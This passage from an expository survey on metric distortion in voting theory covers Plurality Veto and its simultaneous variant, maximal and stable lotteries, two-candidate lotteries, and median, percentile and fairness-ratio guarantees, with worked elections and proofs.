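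Even voters' choices from large groups of candidates don't reveal everything in the ballots. Charikar and colleagues cite a result that no fixed group size k is enough to run plurality or instant-runoff voting in every election. They therefore had to design a new rule, Simultaneous Lottery Veto, which uses stable lotteries in place of voters' first and last choices, which are unavailable. Suppose we draw k − 1 candidates from a lottery, an opponent names one more, and a random voter chooses her favourite of the k. The lottery is stable if the voter chooses a drawn candidate with probability at least 1 − 1/k, whomever the opponent names.

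The rule works in three stages:

1. Draw an arrow from a to b if at least a share θ of the voters prefer a to b, with θ close to 1 when k is large. Keep a group of candidates with no arrows between them, from which one or two arrows lead to every other candidate. Such a group always exists. By the bound of 4/θ − 3, the best candidate in it has a social cost only slightly above the optimum.
2. Give each remaining candidate a starting score equal to their probability in a stable lottery.
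3. Reduce the scores gradually, at rates set by a stable lottery on the reversed ballots, so that unpopular candidates lose points fastest. Elect the last candidate with a positive score.

It is enough for the organiser to know how often each candidate in a group is the voters' favourite and how often their least favourite. People can pick a favourite and a least favourite much more easily than they can rank the whole group.

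The guarantee approaches 3 very slowly, though, because its excess over 3 shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of (log k)/k. With the constants in the proof, k would have to be in the millions before the bound fell below the 3.83 that margins already provide. Larger groups can therefore make up for the missing ballots in principle, but the result doesn't yet give a reason to ask voters about groups of four or five if the rule must be deterministic. For lotteries, groups of three are already very useful, and Cai and colleagues use them to guarantee 7/3.

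## What do full rankings and lotteries add, and what does Condorcet consistency then cost?

With full rankings, a deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion of 3, and a lottery can guarantee 2.1248. Requiring a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one doesn't change the best guarantee for deterministic rules, but it raises the best guarantee for lotteries to 3.

### Pairing voters with other voters' first choices

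Gkatzelis and colleagues reach 3 by pairing the voters with each other. They look for a candidate a for whom every voter i can have a partner j such that i ranks a at least as high as j's first choice. A voter may be her own partner, and nobody can be the partner of two voters. If such a pairing exists, a's social cost is at most 3 times that of any other candidate o:

1. Voter i ranks a at least as high as j's first choice, t, so d(i, a) ≤ d(i, t).
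2. By the triangle inequality, d(i, t) ≤ d(i, o) + d(o, t).
3. Since t is j's first choice, j is at least as near to t as to o. Hence d(o, t) ≤ d(j, o) + d(j, t) ≤ 2d(j, o).
4. Replacing o with a therefore costs voter i at most 2d(j, o). Every voter is a partner exactly once, so the total increase is at most 2SC(o).

Chen's proof for a Condorcet winner also pairs voters, but it needs a different pairing for each rival. Here one pairing works against every rival, because the voters' first choices don't depend on o.

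The hard part was to show that some candidate always has such a pairing. By Hall's theorem, a standard result on matchings, candidate a has one if every group of voters meets this condition: the candidates whom at least one member ranks no higher than a, including a itself, together have at least as many first places as the group has members. Munagala and Wang conjectured in 2019 that a candidate with a similar property always exists, and Gkatzelis and colleagues proved it a year later. Their proof assumes a counterexample exists, takes one with the fewest voters, and derives a contradiction.

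### Plurality Veto on the 21 ballots

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, describe a much simpler way to find such a candidate. Their rule, Plurality Veto, which they had introduced a year earlier, needs only counting:

1. Give each candidate one point for each first place.
2. Go through the voters one by one. Each voter takes a point from the candidate she likes least among those who still have points.
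3. Elect the candidate who loses the last point.

This is how it works in the 21-voter election from the first section, with the groups voting in the order shown:

| Voters | Ranking | Points taken | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 3 from C | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | A, C, B, D | 5 from B | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | B, D, C, A | 7 from A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
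| 6 | C, B, D, A | 1 from A, 2 from B, 3 from C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule elects C. The vetoes also produce the pairing of voters that guarantees a distortion of at most 3. When a voter vetoes a candidate by taking away one of its points, she is paired with a voter who ranked that candidate first, and each veto uses a different partner. The eventual winner still has points when she vetoes, so the vetoing voter ranks the winner at least as high as the candidate she vetoes.

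Plurality Veto also avoids the poor result that Copeland's rule gives in the 101-voter election. One voter ranks candidate w first and 50 rank w last. For w to win, each of those 50 would have to be paired with a different voter who ranks w first, which is impossible. The rule elects o or y, depending on the order of the voters, and y's social cost is only 2.92 times o's.

### A Condorcet winner nobody ranks first

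Candidate C is the Condorcet winner of the 21-voter election, but Plurality Veto does not always elect the Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank four candidates as follows:

- a, w, b, c
- b, w, c, a
- c, w, a, b

Candidate w beats each of the others by two votes to one. But w has no first places, so under Plurality Veto w starts with no points and cannot win. If the voters veto in the order shown, they remove c, then a, then b, and b wins because it is removed last. Each voter could be at distance 1 from both her favourite and w, and 3 from the other two candidates. Then w's social cost is 3 and b's is 7.

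In this election w does have a pairing, since each voter can take the next one on the list as her partner. Only the starting score rules w out. In other elections, the Condorcet winner has no pairing at all. Gkatzelis and colleagues give one with seven voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | b, a, c, d |
| 2 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 1 | b, c, d, a |

Candidate a beats each rival by 4 to 3. The last voter ranks a below everyone else, so she can only be paired with a voter whose first choice is a. No voter ranks a first, so no rule that relies on these pairings can elect a.

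A hybrid rule solves this problem by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and using Plurality Veto otherwise. Adding Condorcet consistency to any deterministic rule in this way doesn't raise its distortion, so the hybrid keeps Plurality Veto's optimal guarantee of 3.

Condorcet consistency makes the hybrid's guarantee weaker than it could be when voters strongly prefer their favourites. If every voter is α-decisive, meaning that her favourite is at most α times as far away as any other candidate, then d(j, t) in step 3 of the pairing proof is at most αd(j, o), and the guarantee falls from 3 to 2 + α. No Condorcet-consistent rule can match this, because the factor for a Condorcet winner still approaches 3 as candidates are added.

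The difference is largest when α is 0, for example when the members of a group elect one of themselves and each ranks herself first. A pairing then guarantees a factor of 2, but in the 100-candidate election described earlier, where every voter is at the same location as her favourite candidate, the Condorcet winner's social cost is 2.83 times the optimum.

### Objections to rules built for low distortion

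Frank and Lederer complain that many of the rules designed to minimise distortion have few other merits. Plurality Veto isn't even anonymous, since the result can depend on which voter cast which ballot. If the groups in the 21-voter election vote in the opposite order, the rule elects B instead of C. In Ana and Ben's election, whoever vetoes first gets their favourite.

Kizilkaya and Kempe regard this as a fatal flaw in practice. Sorting the ballots alphabetically would fix the order and remove the dependence on voters' identities, but the result would then depend on the candidates' names. They also object that a candidate whom every voter ranks second can never win.

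Their solution is for all voters to veto at the same time. Each candidate again starts with one point for each first place. For one unit of time, every voter removes points from her least favourite remaining candidate at a rate of one point per unit of time. A candidate drops out once they have no points left and some voter is still vetoing them. The candidates who remain at the end win, with a tie if there are several.

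In the 21-voter election, 13 voters start by vetoing A, so A's eight points run out after 0.62 of the total time. B drops out at 0.97, and C wins. In the three-ballot election, the scores of a, b and c all reach zero exactly at the end. Nobody vetoes w, so all four candidates tie and w has a chance of winning.

This simultaneous version is anonymous, treats all candidates alike and still has a distortion of 3. Adding one voter who ranks a tied winner first breaks the tie in that candidate's favour. The rule is monotone, so moving a winner up on a ballot never hurts that winner. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) shows that serial dictatorship, in which people take turns to choose, and a 1981 voting-by-veto rule of Moulin's are instances of the same procedure as Plurality Veto.

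But the simultaneous version can let a candidate share the victory even though every voter prefers someone else. Suppose there are two voters:

- c1, c2, c3, c4
- c4, c2, c3, c1

The first voter drains only c4 throughout, and the second drains only c1. Neither vetoes c2 or c3, so all four candidates tie. The rule is therefore not Pareto-efficient, because both voters prefer c2 to c3.

Kizilkaya and Kempe reject the obvious repair, deleting c3 afterwards. The same pairing supports all four candidates, so they see no reason to treat c3 differently. Deletion would also break the rule's geometric property that no losing candidate lies between tied winners, wherever the candidates are located.

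Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, avoids both problems by giving every candidate a tiny number of extra points at the start and giving the voters slightly more time to remove them. In the example, the voters finish draining c1 and c4 just before the end and both turn to c3, who drops out. They then drain c2, who lasts until the end and wins alone. In general, if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the second can no longer win.

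The bonus must shrink as the electorate grows. Rossi proves that a bonus of fixed size, measured as a share of all the points, pushes the distortion above 3 when there are at least three candidates. But first-place shares come in steps of 1/n, and a bonus small enough compared with those steps cannot elect a candidate who would otherwise have lost. With 100 voters and five candidates, any bonus below 1/395 of the total is safe. The repaired rule therefore keeps its distortion of 3, but the bonus doesn't make it Condorcet-consistent. In the seven-voter election, candidate a still has no pairing, so the hybrid has to elect the Condorcet winner separately.

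### Maximal lotteries

A randomized rule can reach a distortion of 3 with much less information. Random Dictatorship elects the first choice of a randomly selected voter, and its distortion is 3 − 2/n with n voters. Voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. But a Condorcet winner whom no voter ranks first has no chance of being elected, so the rule isn't Condorcet-consistent.

It can also elect a candidate far worse than the best one. If 99 voters are at o, and one voter midway between o and w ranks w first, then w wins with probability 1/100, and w's social cost is 199 times o's.

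Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965, are Condorcet-consistent. They come from a game in which two players each name a candidate and a random voter decides which of the two wins. An equilibrium strategy is a lottery whose pick gets, on average, at least half of the votes against any fixed candidate. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only such lottery elects that candidate with certainty.

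In Condorcet's three-voter paradox, the maximal lottery gives each candidate a one-third chance. In the 101-voter election, w beats y by 51 to 50, y beats o by 51 to 50, and o beats w by 100 to 1. The maximal lottery then elects y with probability 99/101 and each of the others with probability 1/101. Its expected social cost is 152, 2.92 times that of o.

Charikar and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3. The near-and-far test from the previous section gives a short proof. For a given distance t from the best candidate, o, let F be the probability that the lottery picks a far candidate, and let q be the share of voters who rank some far candidate above o. As before, each of these voters is more than t/2 from o.

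1. A voter loses more than t only if the lottery picks a far candidate and she ranks every near candidate above it. In equilibrium, the lottery's near candidates and its far candidates tie with each other on average. The probability that a random voter loses more than t is therefore at most F/2. (If the lottery contains no near candidates, o can take their place, because at most half of the voters prefer o to the lottery's pick.)
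2. At most a share q of the voters prefer a randomly picked far candidate to o. For a randomly picked near candidate, the share is at most ½ + q, because a voter who prefers that candidate to o must either prefer it to the far pick or prefer the far pick to o.
3. The lottery's pick gets at least half of the votes against o, so ½ ≤ Fq + (1 − F)(½ + q). This simplifies to F/2 ≤ q.
4. For every t, the probability of losing more than t is thus at most the share of voters who are more than t/2 from o. Adding up over all t shows that the expected loss is at most 2SC(o).

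This is the best possible guarantee for lotteries based only on margins. Suppose every pairwise vote among m candidates is a tie. Any lottery must give some candidate o a probability of at most 1/m. Half of the voters could be located at o, at distance 2 from every other candidate. The other half could be at distance 1 from every candidate and rank o last. The average distance is then 0.5 to o and 1.5 to each of the others, so the distortion is at least 3 − 2/m. Goel and colleagues proved this bound in 2016.

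Even when a lottery's average social cost is guaranteed to be low, the candidate it picks can be much worse. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that any candidate a maximal lottery may pick has a social cost of at most 4 + √17 (about 8.12) times the optimum. Random Dictatorship has no such limit, while Copeland's rule has a lower one, since its winner's social cost is at most 5 times the optimum.

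### Lotteries that use majority results alone

The game that defines the bipartisan set is a version of this one that uses only the majority results. Frank and Lederer prove that its equilibrium lottery has a distortion of 4.

The upper bound follows from the majority-distance formula, under which a candidate k steps from o has a social cost at most 1 + 2k times o's. The lottery picks only members of the bipartisan set, who are in the uncovered set and can therefore reach o in at most two steps. In equilibrium, the lottery is at least as likely to pick a candidate who beats or ties with o as one who loses to o. Of the probability on candidates other than o, at least half is therefore on candidates one step away, and the rest is on candidates two steps away. The average distance is at most 3/2, so the expected social cost is at most 1 + 2 × 3/2 = 4 times o's.

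No lottery based on majority results can do better when there are many candidates. Suppose the number of candidates m is odd and each beats exactly half of the others. Every candidate is then a Copeland winner, so each is one step from half of the others and two steps from the rest. The majority distance from any candidate to o, averaged over all choices of o, is 3/2 × (m − 1)/m. For any lottery, there is therefore some o whose average distance from the lottery's pick is at least this large. The elections that make the majority-distance formula tight do so for all candidates at once, so the distortion can come arbitrarily close to 4 − 3/m, which is 3 with three candidates and about 3.67 with nine.

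For rules limited to majority results, then, chance lowers the best guarantee from 5 to 4, and Condorcet consistency costs nothing.

### Why a Condorcet-consistent lottery cannot beat 3

Full rankings allow lotteries to achieve distortion well below 3, but only if they sometimes reject a Condorcet winner. For example, if there are only two candidates and 51% of the voters prefer w to o, then w is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet-consistent lottery must elect w with certainty. As in the earlier 51–49 example, w's social cost can then be 2.92 times o's. This ratio approaches 3 as the majority shrinks towards one half.

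A lottery without this restriction can give o nearly the same chance as w. Anshelevich and Postl's rule for two candidates makes the probabilities proportional to the squares of the vote shares. With a 51–49 split, it elects w with probability 0.52:

- If o is the better candidate, w costs at most 2.92 times as much, so the expected cost is at most 0.48 + 0.52 × 2.92 = 2.00 times the optimum.
- If w is the better candidate, o costs at most 3.08 times as much, and the expected cost is at most 0.52 + 0.48 × 3.08 = 2.00 times the optimum.

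Maximal lotteries already achieve a distortion of 3, so full rankings cannot improve the guarantee of a Condorcet-consistent lottery. Such a lottery also cannot guarantee lower distortion than the deterministic hybrid.

### From 2.753 to 2.5

We have seen that margins are not enough to bring distortion below 3, and neither is randomization if the lottery elects only voters' first choices. Suppose that each of n voters has her own favourite at distance 1, that another candidate, z, is also at distance 1 from every voter, and that all other distances between voters and candidates are 3. Then z has a social cost of n, and each favourite has a social cost of 3n − 2. A lottery over first choices therefore has a distortion of at least 3 − 2/n, whatever probabilities it uses.

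Charikar and colleagues were the first to guarantee distortion below 3 in every election. They noticed that a maximal lottery's distortion comes close to 3 only when nearly half of the voters are tightly clustered around the best candidate. Then, if clearly more than half of all voters prefer candidate c to candidate e, at least one voter in the cluster does too, so c can't be much farther from the best candidate than e is.

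Their second rule exploits this by removing every candidate outside a weighted uncovered set and then electing a random voter's favourite among those who remain. Using the maximal lottery about 55% of the time, and the second rule with a randomly drawn threshold otherwise, gives a distortion of 2.753.

This remained the best result for three years, until *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) lowered the bound to 2.5 with a coin toss between a maximal lottery and a new rule, Integrated Veto. Integrated Veto runs the simultaneous veto process and elects each candidate with probability proportional to their average score over the whole process, rather than electing the survivor.

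In the terms of the proof above, the probability that a random voter loses more than t is at most q² under Integrated Veto. Under a maximal lottery, it is at most q and also at most ½. Tossing a coin between the two gives at most

$$\tfrac12 q^2+\tfrac12\min\left(q,\tfrac12\right)\le\tfrac34 q$$

The distortion is therefore at most 1 + 2 × ¾ = 2.5. Integrated Veto is safer than the maximal lottery when few voters rank a far candidate above o, and less safe when many do.

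In the three-ballot election with the Condorcet winner w, the maximal lottery elects w, and Integrated Veto gives a, b and c equal chances, so the mixture elects w with probability ½ and each of a, b and c with probability 1/6.

*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) independently arrives at the same rule and proves that 2.5 is the lowest distortion that mixing a veto lottery with a maximal lottery can guarantee, even if the odds of the mixture depend on the ballots.

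### Stable lotteries

The next improvement came from the stable lotteries of the previous section, which extend the game behind maximal lotteries. For any challenger, the probability that a random voter prefers it to all k draws from a stable k-lottery is at most 1/(k + 1). A stable 1-lottery is a maximal lottery.

Suppose again that there are only two candidates, w and o, and that a share p of the voters prefer w. The maximal lottery elects w with certainty as soon as p exceeds one half. Solving the game for k = 2 shows that the stable 2-lottery elects w with probability 3p − 1 when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and with certainty only when p is above 2/3. With a 51–49 split in favor of w, the stable 2-lottery elects w with probability 0.53 and has a distortion of 2.02, compared with 2.92 for the maximal lottery.

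With more candidates, a stable 2-lottery can elect a Condorcet winner with certainty only if at least two-thirds of the voters prefer that winner to each rival. For a stable k-lottery, the required share is k/(k + 1), which rises with k.

Cai and colleagues prove that stable 2-lotteries and stable 3-lotteries both have a distortion of 7/3. Finding a stable 2-lottery requires only the share of voters who rank each candidate first in each group of three, and no rule limited to rankings of three candidates at a time has a lower distortion.

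The proof uses the fact that, in equilibrium, if k + 1 candidates are drawn from the lottery and a random voter chooses her favourite, the chosen candidate has exactly the same distribution as a single draw. A voter's favourite of several draws is usually much better for her than a single draw, but the difference disappears when averaged over all voters.

This helps with the voters who are hardest to account for. A voter located at the best candidate is at distance zero from it, so no multiple of that distance can be as large as her loss under the lottery. Cai and colleagues add a correction for each voter, based on how much nearer to the best candidate her favourite draw tends to be. The required inequality then holds for every voter separately, and the corrections add up to zero because of the balance.

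Cai and colleagues lower the guarantee from 7/3 to 2.1248 by generalizing the game. If a voter prefers the challenger to a share r of the lottery, the voter prefers the challenger to all k independent draws with probability r^k. Cai and colleagues replace r^k with any continuous increasing function of r, prove that a stable lottery still exists, and choose the function that works best in some particularly difficult elections. No choice of function can bring the guarantee below 2.1232, so this family of lotteries can improve on 2.1248 by at most 0.0016.

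Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, independently developed a similar method that randomizes the number of draws. Choosing randomly among 1, 2, 9 and 10 draws gives a distortion of 2.1441, and no fixed distribution over the number of draws can guarantee less than 2.136. Cai and colleagues got the main ideas for their analysis from OpenAI's models, and Shah used one of these models to obtain all the proofs in the 2.1441 paper.

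Lotteries can't improve much further. Tossing a coin between Ana's and Ben's favourites gives a distortion of 2, and Goel and colleagues conjectured that lotteries could guarantee 2 in every election. Two teams independently refuted this. Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved the stronger result in 2022, showing that no lottery based on rankings can guarantee less than 2.1126.

| What the rule uses | Best deterministic guarantee | Best lottery | Best Condorcet-consistent lottery |
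|---|---|---|---|
| Majority results | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Margins | Between 3.18 and 3.83 | 3 | 3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 | 3 |

Condorcet consistency worsens the guarantee only in the last row, and only because of narrow victories. If at least 64.1% of voters prefer the Condorcet winner to each rival, then by the bound for one contest, the winner's social cost is below 2.1248 times the optimum. A rule could therefore elect every such candidate with certainty, use the best stable lottery in all other elections, and still guarantee a distortion of at most 2.1248. Only Condorcet winners with a smaller majority in some contest would have to risk losing.

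### Two candidates are enough

Lotteries over many candidates are hard to explain to voters, and they may include candidates whom most people find unacceptable. Cai, Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much randomness a rule needs to guarantee distortion below 3. They showed that a rule can do this by picking the winner from a list, with equal chances for each entry, and that the list's length need not grow with the number of voters or candidates. Jia and Peng later proved that a list of 164 entries is enough.

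In November 2026 Seddighin and Seddighin reduced the number of candidates in the lottery to two, provided that their chances may be unequal. Two is the minimum, since always choosing a single candidate without a lottery cannot guarantee distortion below 3. No one yet knows whether a fair coin toss between two candidates is always enough.

Their idea is easiest to follow when some candidate b is the first choice of a large share r of the voters. The second candidate, a, comes from a veto process in which everyone takes part but only the first choices of the other voters count. Let o be the best candidate. Then b can be much worse than o only if b's own supporters are far from o, and a can be much worse than o only if the other voters are far from o. The total distance to o limits how much of both can happen at once. With the right odds, the distortion is at most

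$$3-\frac{2r^2}{1-r+r^2}$$

This is 2.85 if a quarter of the voters rank b first, and 7/3 if half of them do.

When no candidate is that popular, the proof is far more complicated and the guaranteed improvement on 3 is extremely small. If the improvement is ε, one can start from 1/ε, take the natural logarithm 4,000 times in succession, and still have a number greater than 1.

The true limit on distortion for lotteries over two candidates may be much lower, but it can't be below 7/3. Peters proved that if a lottery has a distortion below 3 − ε, then at most a share 1 − ε/2 of the voters can prefer any one candidate outside it to every candidate in it. But in some elections, for every pair of candidates there is a third whom almost two thirds of the voters prefer to both.

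For any set of ballots, a computer can quickly find the two candidates and the odds that give the lowest worst-case ratio. In Ana and Ben's election, those odds are even and the ratio is 2.

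## Does the guarantee hold for the median voter and for fairness?

Copeland's rule keeps its distortion guarantee of five when we judge candidates by their distance from the median voter, or by their total distance from the voters farthest from them. For the median voter, no deterministic rule can guarantee less than five, even with full rankings. But Copeland's rule loses its guarantee when we judge candidates by how many voters find them acceptable. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze rule do better by that measure.

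### What a total leaves out

A candidate's total cost doesn't show how that cost is spread among voters. Goel and colleagues compare a candidate whose costs to two voters are unequal with one whose cost to each voter is the average of the two. For example, if the first candidate's costs are 1 and 3 and the second's are 2 and 2, the totals are the same, but the second candidate seems fairer.

Voters who are far from every candidate can also dominate the total distance. In the earlier 51–49 election, the totals were 149 for the winner and 51 for the loser. Adding one voter at distance 1,000 from both candidates would raise them to 1,149 and 1,051 and lower the ratio from 2.92 to 1.09, even though the other 100 voters' distances would stay the same.

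The median doesn't have this problem. A candidate's median cost is the distance to the middle voter when voters are ordered from nearest to farthest, or to the (n/2 + 1)th voter if the number of voters n is even. In the 51–49 election the median cost is 1 for both candidates, with or without the distant voter, so by this measure the majority's choice is as good as the alternative.

### Why no rule can guarantee less than five for the median

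In 2015, Anshelevich and colleagues proved the lower bound with the three ballots of Condorcet's paradox. The distances below simplify the ones Kizilkaya and Kempe use for a more general result in *k-ApprovalVeto* (2025).

| Ranking, best to worst | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| b, c, a | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Median** | **5** | **3** | **1** |
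| **Total** | **18** | **14** | **12** |

If the rule elects a, the winner's median cost is five times c's. If it elects b or c, rotating the candidates' roles gives the same ratio, because the three ballots treat the candidates symmetrically. A rule that uses full rankings can't do better, since the example already specifies every ballot.

For total distance, the worst-case ratio for these ballots is 3. The ratio can be higher for the median, which doesn't depend on how far away the first voter is. She is the only voter who prefers a to c, and she can be so far from all three candidates that we learn nothing from her preference about where a and c are. With total distance, her distance of 10 would be added to both a's and c's totals, which would lower the ratio.

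The proof that Copeland's rule achieves a distortion of 5 starts like the one for total distance but is shorter. Again, D is the distance between the Copeland winner w and the best candidate o. If w reaches o through another candidate y, E is the distance between y and o.

1. As before, at least half of the voters are at least E/2 from o, and at least half are at least (D − E)/2 from o. The median cost of o is therefore at least as large as either number.
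2. The two numbers add up to D/2, so one of them is at least D/4. Hence D is at most four times o's median cost.
3. No voter is more than D farther from w than from o. The median cost of w is therefore at most o's median cost plus D, which is at most five times o's median cost.

If w beats or ties o directly, at least half of the voters are at least D/2 from o, and the same reasoning gives a factor of 3. A Condorcet winner therefore has the same guarantee for the median as for the total. The proof uses only the two-step property, so it also covers every rule that elects from the uncovered set. Anshelevich and Postl showed that a lottery over the uncovered set can lower the guarantee to 4.

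With three or more candidates, plurality voting and the Borda count have no bound on median cost relative to the optimum. Suppose 60 voters are at the same point as two candidates and split their votes evenly between them. Another 40 voters are at the same point as a third candidate, one unit away, who wins under plurality voting. The winner's total cost is only 1.5 times the optimum, but the median cost is 1 for the winner and 0 for the other two. Borda fails in the election from an earlier section where o lost although 89 of the 99 voters were exactly at o.

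### Voters other than the median

We can also judge a candidate by a voter farther along the line. For percentile α, this is the first voter with at least a fraction α of the voters ahead of her. With 100 voters, the 90th percentile is the 91st nearest voter.

Copeland's rule has a distortion of 5 for every α with 1/2 ≤ α < 1. The same proof works, because if half of the voters are at least D/4 from o, so is everyone at or beyond the median position.

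No deterministic rule can guarantee a bound for percentiles below one half, which depend only on the best-served minority. In Ana and Ben's election, any such percentile is the distance of the nearer voter. If the rule elects a, Ben could be exactly at b while Ana is midway between the candidates. The distance from a to its nearer voter is then 1, while the distance from b to its nearer voter is 0, so the ratio is unbounded. The same argument applies with the roles reversed if the rule elects b.

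For percentiles of two thirds and above, the 2015 paper proved a lower bound of only 3. Kizilkaya and Kempe raised it to 5 with longer cycles. For the 90th percentile they use 11 voters and 11 candidates, with each voter's ranking starting one place later in the cycle than the previous voter's. If the rule elects the first voter's top choice, that voter can be at distance 10 from every candidate. The other ten voters can all be at distance 1 from the candidate she ranks last, with one of them at distance 5 from the winner and nine at distance 3. The 90th percentile is the second-farthest voter, so the winner's cost is 5 and the other candidate's is 1.

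Plurality voting does better than Copeland's rule at very high percentiles when there are few candidates. With ten candidates, at least a tenth of the voters rank the plurality winner first, and each of them is at least D/2 from o. The 90th-percentile cost of o is therefore at least D/2, which gives a factor of 3. Anshelevich and colleagues prove this guarantee with m candidates for α of at least (m − 1)/m. With 11 candidates, the guarantee starts at α = 10/11, just above 0.9, so it doesn't contradict the lower bound.

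If an alternative is judged by its distance from the farthest voter, almost any sensible rule guarantees a distortion of at most 3, which is the best possible. The bound holds whenever at least one voter, v, prefers the winner w to the optimal alternative o. The distance D between w and o is then at most twice v's distance from o, and so at most twice the largest distance from any voter to o. Every voter is therefore within three times that largest distance of w. A Copeland winner always has such a supporter, because if every voter preferred o to w, o would have more pairwise wins.

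### A family of rules that protects minorities

Plurality Veto, the rule that guarantees a distortion of 3 for total distance, has the same optimal guarantee for the median as Copeland's rule. Kizilkaya and Kempe prove this in a study of k-approval veto rules. Under these rules, each voter gives one point to each of her top k candidates and later removes k points, each time from the candidate she likes least among those not yet eliminated. When k is 1, the rule is the same as Plurality Veto except in how it handles ties.

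A larger k protects minorities better. If more than a share s/k of the voters put the same s candidates at the bottom of their ballots, none of those candidates can win. With k = 10, for example, slightly more than a tenth of the voters can block a candidate they all rank last. Copeland's rule, by contrast, can elect a candidate whom 49% of the voters rank last.

This protection weakens the guarantees for total distance and for percentiles. For k below the number of candidates, the distortion for total distance is 2k + 1. The distortion at percentile α is 5 if α is at least k/(k + 1), and unbounded otherwise.

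With k = 2, the guarantee therefore starts at two thirds and no longer covers the median. Suppose 60 voters are at the same point as candidate o and rank o first, while the other 40 are one unit away, at the same point as candidates a and b, and rank o last. Candidate o gets 60 points. The 40 voters have 80 vetoes between them and use them on o until o is eliminated. The winner is then a or b, at distance 1 from the median voter, who is at o.

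As k rises, the guarantee stays at 5 but covers fewer percentiles. This is surprising because rules that protect minorities might be expected to do better at high percentiles, which reflect the costs of the worst-served voters. Kizilkaya and Kempe suggest that minority protection may need a different measure of cost.

### The fairness ratio

A percentile depends on one voter's distance and ignores how much farther away the rest are. The fairness ratio, which Goel and colleagues introduced for metric voting, takes all of them into account. Let SC_j(X) be the total cost of candidate X to the j voters farthest from X. The fairness ratio of a winner w is

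$$\max_{1\le j\le n}\ \frac{SC_j(w)}{\min_X SC_j(X)}$$

in the worst case over all consistent metrics. When j is 1, this compares the worst-off voters. When j is n, it compares the total costs, so the fairness ratio is never below the distortion.

For Condorcet's three ballots, the distances that were worst for total cost give candidate a costs of 3, 2 and 1, and candidate c costs of 1, 1 and 0. The ratio of a's cost to c's is 3/1 for the worst-off voter, 5/2 for the two worst-off and 6/2 for all three, so the largest ratio is 3.

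The fairness ratio of Copeland's rule is at most 5. The proof again pairs voters. Each voter v among the j farthest from w gets her own partner v′, who must prefer w to y if v does not. In every case,

$$d(v,w)\le d(v',y)+d(v',o)+d(v,o)$$

If v prefers w to y, this holds because d(v, w) ≤ d(v, y), and the right-hand side is the length of a detour from v to y through o and v′. If v prefers y to w, the detour leads to w instead, and v′ is no farther from w than from y. Each sum on the right covers j different voters, so it can't exceed the total for the j worst-off. Adding up gives

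$$SC_j(w)\le SC_j(y)+2\,SC_j(o)$$

The proof of the bound for total cost uses this same inequality. Here it holds for every j, so the same argument gives an upper bound of 5SC_j(o).

A bound on a rule's fairness ratio also limits how badly the rule can do on many other measures of cost. Goel and colleagues show that if a deterministic rule has a fairness ratio of 5, its winner is no worse than the best candidate would be if every voter's cost for that candidate were multiplied by 5. This holds for any measure that treats voters alike, never falls when someone's cost rises, and is convex, so that evening out the costs never raises it. For instance, the sum of squared distances under Copeland's rule is at most 25 times the optimum.

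The median is not convex, so it needs its own proof. In the first table of this section, a's median cost is five times c's, but the ratios for the worst-off voters are all at most 1.5.

The result also does not extend to lotteries. Random Dictatorship has a fairness ratio of 3 in expectation. But suppose that 99 voters are at one candidate and one voter is at another, one unit away. If each candidate is scored by the square of the total distance to the voters, the better candidate scores 1 and the other scores 9,801. Random Dictatorship elects the worse one with probability 1/100, so its expected score is 99.

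### Distortion and fairness differ by at most two

Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018) prove in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* that a candidate's fairness ratio exceeds their distortion by less than 2 in any election. A slightly looser version of the argument shows why. Let F be the average distance to w among the j voters farthest from w, and let G be the average distance to o among the j voters farthest from o.

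1. The voters farthest from w are on average at most G from o, so w and o are at least F − G apart.
2. Over all voters, the average distance to o is at most G. The average distance to w is therefore at least the distance between w and o, minus the average distance to o.
3. Dividing by the average distance to o shows that w's total cost is at least F/G − 2 times o's.

If a few voters are much farther from w than from o, then w must be far from o, and therefore far from most other voters too.

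The gap can be close to 2 even when almost every voter prefers the winner. Suppose 99 of 100 voters prefer w to o and are at distance 1 from both, while the last voter is at distance 1 from o and 3 from w. The total distance is 102 for w and 100 for o, but the largest distance from any voter is three times as high for w. A similar example works whenever at least one voter prefers another candidate to the winner, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a fairness ratio below 3.

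A deterministic rule that uses full rankings can achieve a fairness ratio of 3. Under Plurality Veto, each voter i can be matched to a different voter j such that i's cost for the winner is at most d(i, o) + 2d(j, o). Summing this over the voters farthest from the winner gives the ratio of 3. Copeland's guarantee of 5 is the best possible for a deterministic rule that uses only pairwise majorities, as it is for total cost. Unlike Copeland's median guarantee, it isn't the best possible among all deterministic rules.

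The 2018 paper also considers filling a committee by electing the Copeland winner, removing that candidate from the ballots and repeating until the seats are full. If a voter's cost is her total distance to all members, the distortion is still at most 5, and the fairness ratio is at most 7. The paper conjectures that the true fairness ratio is lower.

### When acceptability is what counts

Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, measure quality by how many voters accept a candidate rather than by total distance. Each voter accepts every candidate within a certain radius of her position. The loss is the number of voters who accept the most widely accepted candidate minus the number who accept the winner, as a share of the electorate. They use a difference because a ratio could be infinite for any rule.

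A voter who accepts o but rejects w must prefer o to w, so the loss can't exceed the share of voters with that preference. If w is a Condorcet winner, that share is at most one half. In the 51–49 election, the loss is close to that limit if the 49 voters accept only o and the 51 accept both.

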